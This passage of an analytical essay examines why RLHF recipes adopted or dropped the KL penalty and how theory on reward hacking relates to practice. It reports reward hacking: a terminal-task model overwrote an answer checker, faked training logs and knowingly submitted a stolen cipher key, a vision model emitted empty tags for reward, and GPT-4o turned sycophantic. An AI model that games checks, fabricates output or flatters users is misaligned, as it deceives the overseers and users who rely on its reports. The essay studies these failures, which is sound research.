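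The same guarantee makes the reward unhackable as Skalse and colleagues define it, but only over a set of two policies, the trained one and the reference. This set falls under the theorem's exception for finite sets.

On the four control tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used, the method matched or beat every alternative, including the best of their penalties. Penalties that hold a policy near a poor reference policy limit how much it can improve, whereas the repair method uses the reference only for comparison. But in the glucose task, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse. The paper didn't test language models. Its use of the definition is closer to grade 1 than grade 2, because the definition describes what the method achieves but gives no reason for its design.

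In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which language-model responses experts should label to correct an automated judge. If the judge overrates only rare responses, labels on typical ones won't reveal the error. They therefore draw responses from a distribution that covers the responses a model might produce after training against the judge or a moderately corrected version of it.

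In a simplified setting with 100 bad responses that together make up 1 percent of the original model's output, their theorem guarantees that about 1,500 labels chosen this way will find all the bad responses with 95 percent confidence. Even with more than 7,000 labels on typical output, some of the judge's errors would very probably go undetected, and strong optimization would exploit them. They cite both 2024 papers as background and keep the KL-regularized objective, so these citations are grade 1.

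### Adoption

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) argues that KL doesn't make training robust enough and describes a mixed chi-squared penalty, proposed in 2025, as a stronger safeguard against overoptimization. But a limited search, which didn't cover individual model reports, found no released model trained with a chi-squared or Rényi penalty. According to Lambert, regularizers other than KL tend not to carry over from one model to the next in the same line of research. Recent recipes that leave out the KL penalty mostly don't replace it.

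Response length is one practical obstacle to a chi-squared penalty. Suppose training makes each token of a 500-token response 10 percent more likely. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is then about 48, within the range of KL divergences that Anthropic reported in 2022. The ratio itself, which the chi-squared divergence averages, is about $5 \times 10^{20}$. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses would need a tiny coefficient to allow ordinary amounts of training. It would also be hard to estimate, because a few sampled responses would determine almost the entire average. In the exploit example, 60 percent of batches of 512 responses would contain no exploit, and estimates from those batches would be near zero when the true divergence was a million.

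## Why recent training recipes drop the KL penalty

Since 2025, many developers have removed the KL penalty when training reasoning models and agents with verifiable rewards. They often explain why in a sentence or two, and most of their reasons are practical: faster learning, more room to explore, and lower memory use. One reason is closer to theory. Developers cite the 2019 argument that the penalty keeps a policy where its reward model is valid, and conclude that a policy with no reward model doesn't need it. These brief explanations suggest that theorems about reward hacking weren't what kept the penalty in use, since developers would otherwise have had to address them.

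### The removal that others cite

Most of these recipes start from GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. It scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 1 for correct and −1 for wrong, and two of eight answers are correct, the correct answers score 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The KL penalty is a separate term in the training objective, so a developer can delete it without changing anything else.

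*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers. They argue that RLHF aims to align a model without moving it far from where it started, but that a model learning long chains of reasoning "can diverge significantly from the initial model", so the penalty is unnecessary.

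*DAPO* treats the KL penalty as a way to preserve the initial model. Its only citation for this is the InstructGPT paper, whose stated purpose for the penalty was to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model. *DAPO*'s results also don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. The full recipe scored 50 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and plain GRPO scored 30 percent, but the step-by-step breakdown of that improvement has no entry for the penalty.

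The paper's next paragraph, on the choice of reward, does cite theory. The researchers say that reward models usually suffer from reward hacking, citing six works, and instead use a rule that checks the final answer. The six include the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupt rewards and Gao and colleagues' measurements. This citation comes closer to grade 2 than the similar one in the Gemma report, because avoiding a learned reward model does follow from the problem cited. But it supports the choice of reward, which a developer could make without a theorem.

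Removing the penalty also removes the entropy bonus that Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to provide. The DAPO researchers saw entropy collapse in their first runs, with responses to the same prompt becoming nearly identical, and they traced part of this to PPO's clipping rule. The usual rule lets one round of updates raise a token's probability by at most 20 percent, so a token at 0.01 can only reach 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. The researchers raised the upper limit to 28 percent, and entropy recovered.

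### Speed, exploration and memory

*Olmo 3* calls removing the penalty common practice, citing *DAPO*, the GLM-4.5 report and one other paper. Its reason is that removal allows less restricted updates and "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training". The second point at least addresses the penalty's main purpose, and it is based on experience. How well it holds up depends on the measure, since the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's chat score fell by 9.5 points over the reinforcement learning stage.

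*MiMo* (2025), on Xiaomi's reasoning model, claims that removing the KL penalty "unleashes the full potential of the policy model" without making training less stable. *UloRL* (2025), on training with very long outputs, simply follows *DAPO*. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, drops the penalty because the policy and the reference policy together didn't fit in the memory of two H100 processors.

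Two teams tried the KL penalty and then dropped it. One of them, in *Kevin* (2025), trained a model to write programs for graphics processors. When the model's outputs became repetitive and nonsensical, the team added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, but the reward stopped rising. They then replaced the penalty with a limit on the size of each gradient update, which worked.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out tasks in a command-line terminal. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, and their final recipe sets beta to zero. The model card, Ai2's *tmax 9b*, lists the same setting for the released 9-billion-parameter model and gives its checkpoint as step 200 of 500, which is before the point where runs tended to collapse. That checkpoint had done best on Terminal-Bench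 Lite, the benchmark the developers used to choose checkpoints.

Both teams describe the penalty's drawback in terms of the reward that training optimizes. A penalty against overoptimization is supposed to lower that reward, so a lower reward doesn't show that the model got worse. A team worried about Goodhart's law would compare the runs on something else, such as a benchmark that played no part in training. That both teams used the reward instead suggests they already trusted it. The *Tmax* team probably knew of the alternative, since Lambert, a co-author, covers overoptimization at length in his textbook.

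For the largest models, Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* reports that GLM-5's developers removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". It also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy, but doesn't give Moonshot's reason.

| Recipe | Main reason for removal | Support offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
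| *DAPO* | Reasoning models need to move far | InstructGPT paper, for the contrast with RLHF |
| *Olmo 3* | Less restricted updates | Three other recipes, and no harm observed |
| *MiMo* | Better performance | Two other papers from 2025 |
| *UloRL* | Precedent | *DAPO* |
| *Aryabhata 2* | Memory | Hardware limits |
| *Kevin* | Faster learning | Its own experiment |
| *Tmax* | Higher reward | Its own experiment |

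None of these explanations cites a formal result on reward hacking, whether to rebut it or to argue that it doesn't apply. Researchers dropped the penalty much as they had adopted it, on the basis of precedent and short experiments.

A training recipe can leave room to explore without removing the penalty everywhere. Despite its title, *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the penalty but weakens it on tokens where the pretrained model was unsure. It multiplies the penalty by the pretrained model's confidence raised to a power. With a power of 10, a token at 99.9 percent confidence keeps 99 percent of its penalty, while one at 60 percent keeps less than 1 percent. In a test on numbers one digit longer than those in pretraining, powers from 10 to 500 slightly outperformed an ordinary penalty, though with wide error margins. Performance dropped sharply at a power of 10,000, which removes nearly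 all the penalty even from tokens at 99.9 percent confidence, so some penalty was evidently useful in that task.

Models may also stay fairly close to their starting point without a penalty. Lambert describes *RL's Razor* (2026), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that training on a model's own samples favors solutions with a low KL divergence from the original model. He also shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with the penalty coefficient, beta, set to zero, in which the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes while the reward kept climbing. This may explain why dropping the penalty did so little damage to what models already knew. It is less reassuring about reward hacking, because a model can learn an exploit with very little KL divergence.

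### Recipes that keep a penalty

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the KL penalty caused a "catastrophic failure" in which entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, entropy stayed healthy and the reward rose steadily.

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) also found that training collapsed without the penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. At that setting, a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.01 points, which is too little to discourage an exploit that gains a whole point.

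*ReToolSQL* (2026), on turning questions into database queries, uses a KL penalty only for the first 80 steps, with a coefficient of 0.005 for the first 40 and 0.001 for the next 40. Without any penalty, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps and accuracy leveled off early. With the schedule, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept improving. If the penalty were meant to protect against a faulty reward, this schedule would be backwards, because the danger grows as the policy drifts, and the penalty would be gone by then.

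These three papers keep the KL penalty for stability and exploration, so those who kept it and those who dropped it were mostly weighing the same practical considerations. The papers share the oldest purpose in OpenAI's list, which is to use the penalty as an entropy bonus.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that mark answers only as valid or invalid, and argues that a weak KL penalty can narrow a model's output to fewer and fewer of the valid answers. If a network could represent any distribution, the best policy under a very small penalty would be the original model restricted to valid answers, with its variety intact. A real network usually can't represent that policy exactly, so it must trade validity against closeness to the original.

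Suppose the original model gives each of four valid answers a probability of 0.1 and is wrong the rest of the time. Training can reach one of two policies:

| Policy | Chance of a valid answer | KL (nats) | Objective, beta = 0.1 | Objective, beta = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly over the four valid answers | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.845 | 0.899 |
| Concentrated on one valid answer | 0.99 | 2.23 | 0.767 | 0.988 |

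The varied policy scores higher than the narrow one only when beta is above about 0.054. Several recipes use coefficients of 0.001 or less, far below that threshold. The experiments in which a tiny penalty preserved entropy don't refute this, since the theory describes the optimum and those runs may have stopped well short of it. The result is about lost variety and assumes that the validity check is correct.

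### When a check replaces the reward model

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument that verifiable rewards make the penalty unnecessary, in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They train models to reason more briefly, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer within a length limit and 0 otherwise. In RLHF, they argue, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable. A program that compares an answer with the known one, or counts tokens, is equally reliable on any response. The penalty then only restricts learning, and the reference policy it requires takes up memory and computation.

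The extremal Goodhart argument supports a KL penalty when the reward becomes unreliable far from the reference policy, so the penalty is less necessary when the reward stays reliable there. Lambert similarly says in his lecture that verifiable rewards are "much less prone to overoptimization" and that the penalty therefore plays a smaller role.

Neither cites a formal result for this argument. Zhao and colleagues cite Jaques and colleagues' 2019 dialogue paper, Stiennon and colleagues' summarization paper, and other work on training methods. They don't test the argument separately, because their experiments changed the normalization and the length reward along with the penalty. The complete method cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average output from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0 to 59.9 percent.

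Skalse and colleagues' result on unhackability implies that a proxy identical to the true reward is safe to optimize without limit. Citing it would have strengthened the argument for dropping the KL penalty, but it would also have made clear that the argument holds only if the check measures everything the designer wants.

A check of the final answer is usually a hackable proxy, even if it never misjudges an answer. Suppose a designer values a correct answer with sound reasoning at 3, a correct answer with bogus reasoning at 1, and a wrong answer at 0. The check gives any correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. A policy that reasons soundly half the time and is otherwise wrong averages 0.5 on the check and 1.5 in value to the designer. A policy that always reaches the correct answer with bogus reasoning averages 1 on both. The proxy is hackable because switching from the first policy to the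 second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

The argument therefore supports the narrow claim that checking answers removes one important source of error, a learned reward model's failure to generalize. Developers dropped the penalty mainly where the informal Goodhart argument gives less reason to have one, and most ordinary RLHF recipes still include it, so we can infer less about theory from its removal.

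### Models that game the check

Ivison and colleagues looked for reward hacking in their terminal model and found behavior they hadn't seen in the model before reinforcement learning. In two runs of one task, the model replaced the answer-checking file with a filter that did nothing. In two runs of another, it wrote a fake version of the machine learning program Caffe and invented training logs instead of training an image classifier. In two more runs, it built a stand-in for a graphics program and had the stand-in print fake output.

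All of these attempts scored zero, so the benchmark's tests caught them. The researchers also thought the model's written reasoning showed it simplifying a task that had become too hard, rather than trying to fool the test. A revised version of the paper describes different cases, in which the model's behavior is harder to excuse. When asked to break a cipher, the model imported the secret key from the program's internals, described this as a cheat it needed to fix, and then submitted it anyway. The researchers checked only lightly, and they leave open how far their training recipe caused the behavior.

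In the visual-spatial experiments, the hacking did earn reward. A rule gave credit for putting observations between a pair of tags before the answer, and the model sometimes left the tags empty. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra empty pairs of tags, which made them longer without adding any thought. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* concludes that the reward functions need more work. Neither trick involved a learned reward model, and the rules worked as written on every response but measured the wrong thing.

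Whether a KL penalty would help depends on how the reference policy behaves. Suppose a test gives a reward of 1 to any program that passes, and the reference policy writes a genuine solution once in 100 attempts and tampers with the test once in 10,000. Both get the same reward, so the exact optimum of the penalized objective multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, whatever the penalty coefficient beta. Tampering therefore remains about 1 percent of passing attempts. Without the penalty, a policy that always tampers scores as well as one that always writes genuine solutions.

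On a harder task, where a genuine solution appears only once in a million attempts, tampering accounts for 99 percent of the passing attempts by the same calculation. The penalty keeps the model's behavior close to the reference policy's, which helps least on tasks where the model can most easily find a way to cheat. Liu and colleagues tested penalties against a language-model judge and found hacking at every weight they tried.

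### Limits on drift from the sampling policy

Many of the newer recipes still limit how far the policy moves, but they measure that movement from a different starting point, the sampling policy, which is the version of the model that generated the current batch of responses. Updating the model on those responses is only valid if the updated model would have produced them with roughly similar probabilities.

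The probabilities the model assigns when generating a response can differ from those computed in training, even before the model is updated on that response. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the programs produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In large systems, training also continues while long responses are being generated, so an older version of the model may have written part of a response.

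Ivison and colleagues attribute part of their instability to such mismatches. Raising the numerical precision of the model's output layer reduced the mismatches. Tasks that needed many rounds of tool use worsened the instability, which increased after 10 model turns and didn't occur in pilot runs with fewer than 5.

They also replaced GRPO's clipping with DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization). PPO and GRPO look at the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when sampled. DPPO looks at the difference between the two, and leaves a token out of the update if the difference is too large. The two rules can disagree completely:

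| Probability when sampled | Current probability | Ratio | Within a 20 percent ratio limit? | Difference | Within a difference limit of 0.1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 5.00 | No | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | Yes | 0.15 | No |

A small change in a rare token's probability hardly affects what the model writes, but the ratio of the new probability to the old one can be very large. A change in a common token's probability can matter much more. Tiny numerical errors also produce large ratios for rare tokens, so ratios are a noisy guide in these systems. Lambert says that GLM-5's method, IcePop, and a rule in Kimi's recipe do the same job as DPPO, by leaving out tokens whose probabilities have moved too far. *Olmo 3* uses truncated importance sampling, which reweights each token by a ratio of this kind and caps the weight.

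*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains the models in its small experiments from scratch, so there is no reference policy to stay near. The researchers still add a KL penalty to their GRPO baseline, measured from the policy that generated the samples. Without it, errors grew during training when rewards came only at the end of a task. The researchers say the penalty keeps the policy close to the data used for its updates.

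A limit on each update would be just as necessary if the reward were perfect, and it does little to contain the effects of a faulty reward, because its starting point moves with the policy. Suppose tampering with a test begins with a token that has a probability of 0.0001, and the tampering earns full reward. If the limit lets the probability change by up to 0.1 per round, it could reach 0.5 in five rounds, with new samples each time. Small learning rates slow the actual changes, but the limit doesn't stop them from adding up. A KL penalty measured from the reference policy would apply to the full 3.9 nats of divergence at that token, however many rounds the change took.

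In practice, a penalty designed for one problem can help with the other. In *Ring-Zero*, IcePop only delayed the collapse until about step 2,700, while the ordinary KL penalty kept the numerical gap under control. In an unexplained result, Gao and colleagues observed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty. That would be a reason to expect some protection from the newer limits, but the developers who adopted them justify them by stability.

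## What practitioners say about theory and trial and error

People who train language models explain their choices at more length in talks and interviews than in published recipes, and most describe trial and error.

### Art, tweaks and scaffolding

Ross Taylor, who led Meta's Galactica language model and later worked on reasoning for Llama, called machine learning "a heavily empirical science" in a mid-2025 interview with Interconnects, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*. He was explaining that talent in a laboratory means designing the smallest useful experiment and iterating fast, helped by hard work, good infrastructure and resources. He also thought the best open research on reasoning had been simple changes to GRPO, such as removing the KL term.

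*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) lists more than 20 implementation details from a reproduction of OpenAI's 2020 summarization results. John Schulman and Barret Zoph called their seminar on ChatGPT's development *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025). Post-training is everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text. Berkeley CS 288's *Posttraining* (2026) introduces the KL penalty as "Tweak #1", which stops a model from repeating "Excellent!" 100 times when the reward model gives the word a high score.

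These labels describe how people work now and are poor evidence of where a method came from. For example, the KL penalty came from a derivation in control theory, but students still learn it as a tweak.

Lambert makes a more specific claim in his 2026 lecture on regularization. He calls most regularizers other than the KL penalty "scaffolding", which developers add to stabilize one setup and simplify away in the next model generation. He gives three examples:

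- InstructGPT's developers mixed the pretraining objective into reinforcement learning.
- Some developers add a term to DPO that keeps the preferred response likely in absolute terms, since DPO alone only makes it likelier relative to the rejected one.
- Meta trained Llama 2's reward model to leave a larger gap between two responses when labelers had strongly preferred one. If the required margin is 1, a gap of 1 between the scores gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

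Lambert doesn't apply the word to the KL penalty, but the adaptive controller of 2019 fits his description. Hugging Face's training library TRL included a version of the controller until developers deleted it in a rewrite. Ai2's training code now uses a fixed beta of 0.05. If the controller's form had come from a theorem, someone would probably have had to argue for removing it.

### Schulman's chain of approximations

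Schulman is the most useful source because he worked on both InstructGPT and the overoptimization measurements. In his invited conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (2023), he described a proxy as a "locally-valid approximation" to an objective that is hard to compute. He presented RLHF as a chain of such approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

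Lambert summarizes the three sources of error in the talk. Approximation error arises because the reward model can't fit preferences perfectly, and a larger reward model should reduce it. Estimation error arises because the reward model overfits its training comparisons, so more comparisons should help. Optimization error arises because the policy trains too hard against the reward model, which a KL penalty or early stopping addresses.

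The three names come from statistical learning theory, where "optimization error" usually means that training stopped short of the best solution. Lambert uses the term in his summary to mean nearly the opposite. Separating the three errors gives a helpful checklist, but it doesn't show how large each one is in a given run. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert calls it an open question which of them causes the failures seen in chat models.

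Lambert attended the talk and described it in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. The talk opened with Goodhart's law and was "not very technical". Lambert was frustrated that public research measured overoptimization with simulated preferences, and he was surprised that Schulman was "pretty convinced by the scaling laws". Schulman was therefore relying on measured curves, which he had helped produce, and Lambert mentions no theorem in his notes.

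In an earlier interview on the Talk RL podcast, Schulman said that the quality of preference data often matters more than algorithmic details. He worried more about consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers, than about random disagreement between labelers. A developer can counter the preference for longer answers by instructing labelers to reward brevity.

Schulman also described a failed attempt to improve the method. On WebGPT, a 2021 system that answered questions by browsing the web, labelers could spend half an hour comparing two answers, but training used only which one they preferred. The team also collected ratings for coherence and factual accuracy, but using them hardly helped. He said the simple method "seems kind of dumb" but had been hard to beat.

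### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare case of a large laboratory describing a reward that went wrong in a released model.

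The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.3 and 0.8. If user ratings have half the weight of the primary reward, the honest answer scores higher, 1.15 to 1.00. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.40 to 1.30, although the primary reward hasn't changed.

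Several checks should have caught the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

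The A/B tests were a weaker check than they appeared. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. A model that learned to flatter users would do well on both the reward and the tests. Anthropic's researchers had described this weakness in 2022, warning that their training and test reward models might share errors.

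Nearly all the changes that OpenAI announced in this account concern evaluation and release:

- It will treat problems of behavior, such as deception or personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- It will give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing, and may add an opt-in trial before release.
- It will add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
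- It will announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

In an earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to refine "core training techniques" and system prompts, but didn't say which techniques. The longer account cites no formal result and doesn't mention Goodhart's law, KL penalties, ensembles or optimization budgets.

The theorems would have been of limited help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on omitted attributes gives a reason to expect harm when a reward leaves out something people value, but a developer still has to discover that the missing attribute is candor. The expert testers came closer to discovering this than any formula could have. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered it risky to use thumbs-up data at all and wrote, "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

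### Influence through people and vocabulary

The best argument for theory is that researchers learn a way of thinking about proxies from it and use it in project after project, even though they may never cite the work they learned it from.

OpenAI's 2022 post on measuring Goodhart's law called the law "something we have to grapple with" when an objective is costly to measure, and said that the company's researchers had to be careful not to optimize a proxy too much. The post then explained some of the mathematics they used to keep track of the true objective.

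One piece of that mathematics estimates how best-of-n would perform without running it repeatedly for each n. A developer draws $N$ responses once, measures the true reward of each, and ranks them by proxy score from 1 (worst) to $N$ (best). The response with rank $i$ is the best of a random subset of size $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

because the other $n-1$ members must all come from the $i-1$ responses ranked below it. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives the expected result. Suppose four responses, from lowest to highest proxy score, have true rewards of 1, 2, 4 and 3. The estimates for best-of-1 to best-of-4 are 2.50, 3.17, 3.25 and 3.00, so the true reward rises and then falls.

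OpenAI used this estimator on WebGPT, so a laboratory has applied formal work on Goodhart's law, broadly defined. But the formula only makes the measurement more efficient, and researchers still use the curve to decide where to stop. The post contains no example of a theorem that changed a training decision.

Some researchers also connect the two fields personally, as David Krueger did for unhackability and ensembles. Drake Thomas, a co-author of the 2024 heavy-tail paper, lists Anthropic as his affiliation, but a footnote says he did the work while not at Anthropic. MATS, a research program in AI safety, lists him and Thomas Kwa as its fellows for the paper. Drake Thomas could raise the theorem with colleagues who train models, but nothing public shows that Anthropic changed a reward or a penalty because of it.

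Some of the influence went from practice to theory. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's scaling-law paper included a formula for normally distributed noise, and one of Kwa and colleagues' theorems generalizes a consequence of that formula.

Schulman may also have brought theory to RLHF from his earlier work on TRPO (trust region policy optimization), the predecessor of PPO. TRPO improves a policy using an approximation that is accurate only near the current policy, and limits each step by KL divergence. This closely resembles his later description of a proxy as a locally valid approximation. A theorem in the TRPO paper bounds the approximation's error, but the penalty it recommends would have made the steps very small, so the researchers chose a looser limit themselves. If this was the source of his thinking, theory did reach RLHF through him, but it was a theory of stable learning that had little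 to do with faulty rewards.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that such work is useful partly because "taking ideas from theory to practice" builds expertise for later alignment research. The ideas he mentions include debate and recursive reward modeling, which are proposals for supervising capable systems. These are less formal kinds of theory than a theorem about Goodhart's law.

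The theory's vocabulary also spreads more easily than its results. Lambert's textbook chapter cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the general point that misalignment will matter more as models become part of society, but they didn't prove that. Lambert also seems to say that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues, whom he cites, found no such benefit. A reader could learn the vocabulary of overoptimization from this chapter and still set the penalty for a reason that the measurements don't support.

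Practitioners mostly don't discuss whether formal results on reward hacking have changed training decisions. A limited search found no statement by laboratory staff that any had, and no denial either.

### What each view predicts

The view that theory shaped RLHF design has two versions, which lead to different predictions. One is that theorems influenced design through papers, and the other is that informal ideas influenced it through people.

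| View | Dates | Reference lists | When a safeguard becomes inconvenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial and error, or borrowing from other fields | Practice comes before the theorem | Earlier systems and experiments | Developers drop it after short tests |
| Theorems, through papers | The theorem comes first | Theorems, as reasons for choices | Developers argue that the theorem doesn't apply |
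| Informal ideas, through people | The idea comes first | Possibly nothing | Developers drop it where they trust the reward |

The KL penalty and ensembles were both in use before the unhackability result, which counts against the view that theorems led to them. The dates don't help decide between the other two views, because Christiano and Dario Amodei discussed Goodhart's law in print in 2016, before they worked on the 2019 paper that brought the penalty to language models.

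RLHF papers mostly cite earlier systems and experiments. This best fits the view that RLHF design came from trial and error, but it can't refute the view that theory influenced design through people, since that kind of influence might leave no citations. Because the second view is compatible with any reference list, reference lists can't support it either.

The removal of the KL penalty is a better test. Developers removed it mainly where a program checks the answer and usually kept it with learned reward models, as someone thinking informally about Goodhart's law would advise. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, reasons similarly. According to the hosts' summary of his late-2025 interview in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1*, he considers RLHF and training on verifiable rewards mathematically alike and thinks the real difference is how far one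 can trust the signal.

Trial and error could also have produced this pattern. A developer who removes the penalty and gets gibberish, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, will restore it without any theory. The cases that help distinguish theory from trial and error are those where the reward is untrustworthy but short tests favor removing the penalty. In one such case, Liu and colleagues trained without the penalty against a language-model judge that could be fooled. Their decision favors the trial-and-error explanation, but it comes from a single research project.

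### What laboratories don't publish

All of this evidence comes from what people chose to publish. Lambert wrote in 2023 that many companies at a machine learning conference said they couldn't disclose how much they relied on clever reward design. Casper et al. (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found relatively little public work that systematically examined RLHF's flaws, and they proposed standards for disclosure.

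If a laboratory doesn't say that a theorem influenced its training decisions, that is stronger evidence against influence when laboratories usually disclose such things. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a theorem influenced a particular decision. Finding no statement lowers that estimate to 8 percent if laboratories disclose such influences 80 percent of the time, but only to 28 percent if they disclose them 10 percent of the time.

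Detailed reports such as *Olmo 3* are closer to the first case, but they come from a biased sample. The researchers best known for working on both theory and practice have mostly been at OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish much less about their current training. Influence through people would therefore be most likely in the laboratories that outsiders can observe least.

Published papers can also overstate the role of theory. Researchers may cite a theorem to support a choice they had already made by trial and error, and those who prove theorems have reason to emphasize practical uses. Whether a paper gives a theoretical reason for a design choice is therefore an imperfect guide to whether theory influenced it, and nobody has measured how reliable that guide is.

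### Later explanations as warnings

A theorem published too late to explain why developers adopted a safeguard can still show when the safeguard will fail. Kwa and colleagues, for example, conclude from their results that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked with imperfect rewards. Without this finding, a developer who credits the penalty with that success might rely on it for a new kind of reward with much larger errors.

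They also studied what happens when a developer uses no KL penalty and instead keeps only the responses whose proxy reward is above a threshold. This is close to best-of-n, which keeps roughly the top $1/n$ of responses. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises.

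Suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so it averages 0 before selection. Compare an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ (for $t$ above 1) with one that exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

| Share of responses kept | Average true reward, $1/t^2$ tail | Average true reward, $e^{-t}$ tail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.76 |

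With the heavy-tailed errors, almost every response in the top 0.01 percent is there because of a large error, and good responses are barely more common among them than bad ones. A developer who switched from a KL penalty to best-of-n with a large n would have the same problem.

Before training on a new reward, a developer can therefore score a large sample of ordinary responses and see how quickly the extreme scores thin out. Since sampling misses the rarest errors, bounding the reward is worthwhile even when the sample looks safe.
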